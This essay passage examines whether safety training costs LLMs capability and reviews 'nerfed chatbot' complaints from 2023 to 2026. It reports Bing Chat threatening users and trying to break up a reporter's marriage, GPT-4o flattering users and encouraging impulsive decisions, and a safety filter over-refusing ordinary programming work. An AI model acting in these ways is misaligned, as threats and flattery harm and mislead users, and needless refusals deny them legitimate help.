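If the damage comes from changing too many weights, it might help to change fewer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to make training cheaper. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and adds a small correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

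W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A.

The rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary training can adjust nearly 17 million numbers independently. With r = 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. A then measures how strongly one particular pattern is present in the input, and B pushes the output in one fixed direction by that amount. If the pattern is absent, the correction doesn't change the output.

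Earlier research suggested that a low-rank change to the weights might be enough for refusal, because a single direction in a model's internal activity often controls whether it refuses. But when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all the weights on DirectRefusal, the changes in most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100. They suspected that most of this change was unnecessary and interfered with the weights that the model uses to reason.

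They tested the idea on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using DirectRefusal, the dataset that had done the most harm. With r = 1, the models became about as safe as fully retrained ones, and their reasoning scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals. The 14-billion-parameter model dropped slightly on programming and the 8-billion one on AIME, while the 7-billion one improved across the tests. Changing only 16 layers in the middle of the network was often enough.

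This result is hard to reconcile with the theory from Hacker News. If learning to refuse harmful requests necessarily damaged a model's reasoning, the LoRA models should have got worse too, since they were trained on the same refusals, but they mostly didn't. The result also counts against the definition of the safety tax in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which holds that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. It is more consistent with the survey's weaker observation that earlier remedies left a slight loss.

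But LoRA did not work well when Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave the same kind of safety training to an ordinary chat model. Their mathematical analysis of a much simpler model suggests a reason. When the rank is higher than the new task needs, the damage to an old ability is roughly proportional to the excess rank divided by the complexity of that ability. Reasoning is complex enough to tolerate some excess rank, but following instructions may not be. They also did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model out of refusing, so their results don't show whether such a small correction would withstand a determined attacker.

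Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, worked on chat models and restricted the direction of each change instead of its rank. Training proceeds in small steps, and for each step the algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of how much the training loss would change with each weight. The researchers calculate one gradient, g, for safety and a few others for general skills such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. They then remove from the safety gradient whatever it shares with the others:

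g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg).

Here U holds the directions that matter for general skills, and Uᵀg is how far the safety gradient g points along each of them. Suppose a model had only two weights, the safety gradient was (3, 4), and general skills depended only on the first weight. The method would remove the 3 and train with (0, 4). Safety improves more slowly, but the step leaves general skills roughly unchanged. The important directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them periodically.

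Sun and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, using imitation training followed by direct preference optimization. The average gain across their tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. These averages appear to combine safety with knowledge and helpfulness, so they don't measure how much ability the method preserved, and a big improvement in safety could hide a small loss elsewhere. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is approximate and covers only the skills for which they calculated gradients. They also say that interference between gradients is just one cause of the alignment tax. Poor data or badly judged refusals would need other fixes.

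A newer approach stops relying on imitation. *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, teaches a reasoning model to think about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. This seems a sensible direction, given how much better reinforcement learning preserved old skills in the experiments by Shenfeld's group.

### What the experiments leave out

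All these experiments used fairly small open models and added safety training as a separate step at the end. In *Safety Tax*, by Huang and colleagues, that step contained only harmful questions, whereas safety examples made up about 3% of the mix in the work by Bianchi's group. Ending training with only refusals is a good way to demonstrate forgetting, but it would be an odd way to build a product. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of what companies do, and they quote DeepSeek's description of R1, whose final stage trained for helpfulness and harmlessness while continuing to improve its reasoning. The 31-point drop shows what careless safety training can do to a model of this size, but it is a poor estimate of what users of ChatGPT or Claude have lost.

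Safety training didn't prevent the models released in 2026 from being extremely capable, whatever its other effects. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, up from 83% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions. OpenAI describes Astra as its best-aligned model so far.

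Safety training could still have made Astra less capable. Testing this would require comparing Astra with a version that had all the same training except the safety part, and OpenAI has not published results for one. The ExploitBench score without safeguards does not provide that comparison, because a model can run without its public safeguards and still have had safety training. On a test where Astra already scores 98%, a version without safety training could hardly score higher, so any loss would have to show up on harder problems or in work that no benchmark covers.

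OpenAI admits that Astra's extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

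## Complaints that chatbots were nerfed after launch, 2023 to 2026

Most people who call a chatbot lobotomized are comparing it with how it behaved earlier, not with its base model, which they have never used. The word caught on in February 2023, when Microsoft was testing Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. In its first week, Bing Chat threatened users, declared its love for them, and tried to get a reporter to leave his wife. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge*, Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying the chatbot's responses could go wrong after 15 or more messages.

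Microsoft then limited people to 50 messages a day and five per conversation. Ars Technica ran the headline *Microsoft "lobotomized" AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy* (2023), and Gizmodo ran *Mourn the Death of Sydney, Microsoft's Lobotomized AI*, using the chatbot's early code name. "Nerfed" comes from video game players, who use it when an update weakens a weapon. They took the word from Nerf, a brand of foam toy guns. Chinese users say 降智, roughly "dumbed down".

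Bing Chat's cap on conversation length didn't make the first five answers any worse. The chatbot also stopped talking about itself, and outsiders couldn't tell whether new hidden instructions, a filter or more training caused this. Its fans mostly missed its personality, and their complaints didn't include any before-and-after test of its abilities.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. The researchers gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI made available to developers. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%, which got much less attention.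 Fortune ran an article by Confino (2023) under a headline about ChatGPT falling from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem". A commenter on Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023) blamed catastrophic forgetting and said that OpenAI kept "lobotomizing" the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program that always answers "prime" would therefore score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, though neither can recognise a prime. If the test also included 500 numbers that aren't prime, both programs would score 50%.

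Narayanan and Kapoor tested the composite numbers missing from the earlier test, using 500 products of two primes. The March GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version nearly always guessed that it wasn't. The March version wrote out some working, but it only listed possible divisors and then wrote that none of them worked, without doing the divisions.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised their paper to include non-prime numbers, and GPT-4's scores became 84% in March and 51% in June. About two thirds of the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so a model that used the last digit to reject those and called every other number prime would score about 84% on a random sample. Narayanan and Kapoor had prevented this shortcut by leaving out numbers with small factors. The March version may have done little more than use the shortcut, since its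 working in the paper's example began by checking whether the number was even. The June version usually skipped the working, and its average answer on the original test was four characters long, compared with 821 for the March version.

The paper's other tests of GPT-4 are more informative:

| Test | March 2023 (%) | June 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting happy numbers, when told to reason step by step | 83.6 | 35.2 |
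| Counting happy numbers, without that instruction | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as the model wrote it | 52 | 10 |
| The same code with the surrounding text removed | 52 | 70 |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21 | 5 |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 gives 82, then 68, then 100, then 1. The June version was slightly better at counting happy numbers without an instruction to reason, but much worse with one, because it mostly didn't follow the instruction. Its code also improved, but it put formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running. The drop of about four points on the exam is the best candidate for an actual loss of knowledge.

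Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour, and they found no evidence that GPT-4's capabilities had declined. That seems right about the primes. But a user whose prompt worked in March and failed in June had good reason to be annoyed, as they also say. That July, OpenAI conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", in a statement that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted.

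None of this shows that RLHF was the cause. The June version answered fewer sensitive questions, so OpenAI had probably done more safety training, but it could have changed many other things in the same update. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, the developer Simon Willison doubted that there was much of a decline and thought it more likely that people were noticing old flaws as the novelty wore off.

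In December 2023 users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy", leaving tasks half done or telling them to fill in the rest of the code themselves. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and hadn't intended the change in behavior.

### GPT-4o learns to flatter

In April 2025, preference training made a chatbot worse. On the 24th and 25th, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday the 27th to limit the damage, and on Monday the 28th it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

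OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the cause. The company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

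As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't shown how much each change contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. Still, its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and the explanation fits how RLHF works, since people often like flattery.

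Before launch, the update's test scores generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery and released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The episode gives critics of RLHF a strong case, though not quite the usual one, because OpenAI didn't report any loss of ability in mathematics or coding, and the problem wasn't too much safety training. It also supports the suspicion that companies change models without telling users. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name, and it didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

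### Claude's serving bugs in 2025

Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But in August 2025 users began to report that Claude was giving worse answers. Though Willison remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, this time Anthropic admitted that a faulty update to the software that runs its models had affected some Opus 4.1 requests for 56.5 hours.

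InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation of the three faults. The first bug sent some requests to servers meant for a different length of text. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), this bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and got worse in the final week. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on some servers, which corrupted the text as Claude produced it. The third was a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip. It interfered with the step that picks out the most likely next words.

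A bug that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. If 1% of messages go to the wrong server at random, someone who sends 35 messages has a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Commenters on Hacker News quoted Anthropic's figure that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. One of them had never noticed a problem, but used Claude through Google's cloud, where the bug affected less than 0.0004% of requests. Users who were affected and users who weren't could all describe their experience accurately and still disagree about whether Claude had got worse.

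Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison's post on *Anthropic* (2025) quotes a second reason, that the company's privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next round of complaints was about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude. The best-known evidence was an analysis on GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, the analysis found that between late February and early March Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost straight away. It also made more mistakes and needed more correction. The analysis linked these changes to Claude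 thinking less.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that part of the data had probably been misread. Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning, so less of it would be visible even if Claude was thinking as much as before. That is a fair objection to the claim about thinking, but it doesn't explain why Claude would read fewer files.

On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes. In one of them, on 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster. Users could raise the setting again, but most didn't, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

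The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money for people who came back to a session after more than an hour away. The program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude kept editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Code reviews and automated tests didn't catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. They fixed it on 10 April.

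On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. They took the line out on 20 April.

None of these changes altered the models' weights, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, did not have these problems, so RLHF can't explain the decline.

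The postmortem fits much, but not all, of what users had reported. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had found Claude sloppy even at maximum effort, so the lower default effort can't have caused his problem, though the deleted reasoning might have. In Laurenzo's analysis, the decline began in late February, before any of the three changes. One possible cause is a feature from early February that let the model adjust how much reasoning it did, but Anthropic didn't list it among the faults.

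Other figures in the press are harder to use. Nolan's later article, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), cites the security company Veracode, which found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These are two different models, so the comparison can't show that either got worse after launch, and the difference is tiny. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That figure does track Claude over time, but it covers defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%.

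Many users didn't believe Anthropic's account. The company had at first defended the changes as responses to feedback, and some users said they felt "gaslit". They suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic said that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower default effort is somewhat hard to reconcile with that statement, because Anthropic chose a setting that it knew made the model slightly less intelligent. It announced the change in the program, but many people missed the notice. The users' suspicion is reasonable, since less thinking uses less computing power, but nobody has shown that this was the motive.

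### The complaints of summer 2026

In July 2026, users complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had been nerfed. OpenAI said it had temporarily changed the model's reasoning effort in experiments. One user said the setting had dropped from 960 to 128, but this was the user's own reading of it, not a figure from OpenAI.

The same month, users complained that the safety filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 treated ordinary programming as high-risk and handed it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *GPT-5.6 Sol首批内测结果来了* (2026). The filter supposedly even blocked a question about how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". This is over-refusal, but users who don't notice the switch will also think that Fable 5 has become stupid.

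Similar complaints about GPT-6 Astra began in September, only a few days after its release. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reported that Chinese-speaking users seemed to be the most affected, and that many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to a cheaper model. The article cited a new version of the app as a sign that OpenAI was fixing the problem, and some users said the update helped a little. User reports and an app update are weak evidence that there was a problem or that OpenAI was fixing it.

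Some users tested Astra by asking it to draw a cormorant on a bicycle, a test with the same weakness as Bubeck's unicorn. A cleverer test used the fact that language models are bad at being random. A web page gave users three random challenges to put to Astra, then compared the answers with those typical of different GPT models, much as janus could have recognised text-davinci-002 by how often it gave 97 as a random number. If the test works, it could detect a substituted model, but it might not detect a change if OpenAI had kept the same weights and lowered the effort.

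### Telling the causes apart

Small declines are hard to detect even with good tests. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and a change lowers this to 67%. If testers ask each version n separate questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about

√(2 · 0.7 · 0.3 / n).

A three-point drop is twice the standard error only if the sample size is nearly 1,900. Almost nobody asks a chatbot that many comparable questions in a week and marks the answers. Users can more easily notice a strange new habit, such as Claude forgetting why it had edited a file. A saved example of such a habit helps engineers more than a general feeling that the model is dumber.

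| Possible cause | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| New weights | Dated versions of the model score differently on the same large test, with the same prompt and settings |
| Lower reasoning effort | Quality returns when the user raises the setting |
| System prompt | Quality returns when testers remove the new instructions and change nothing else |
| Lost context | The model does well in a fresh conversation and badly in a long or resumed one |
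| Serving bug | The same request works on one cloud service or server and fails on another |
| Filter | A harmless rewording gets a normal answer, or a log shows that a different model replied |
| User expectations | People who don't know the dates rate old and new answers to the same prompts equally |
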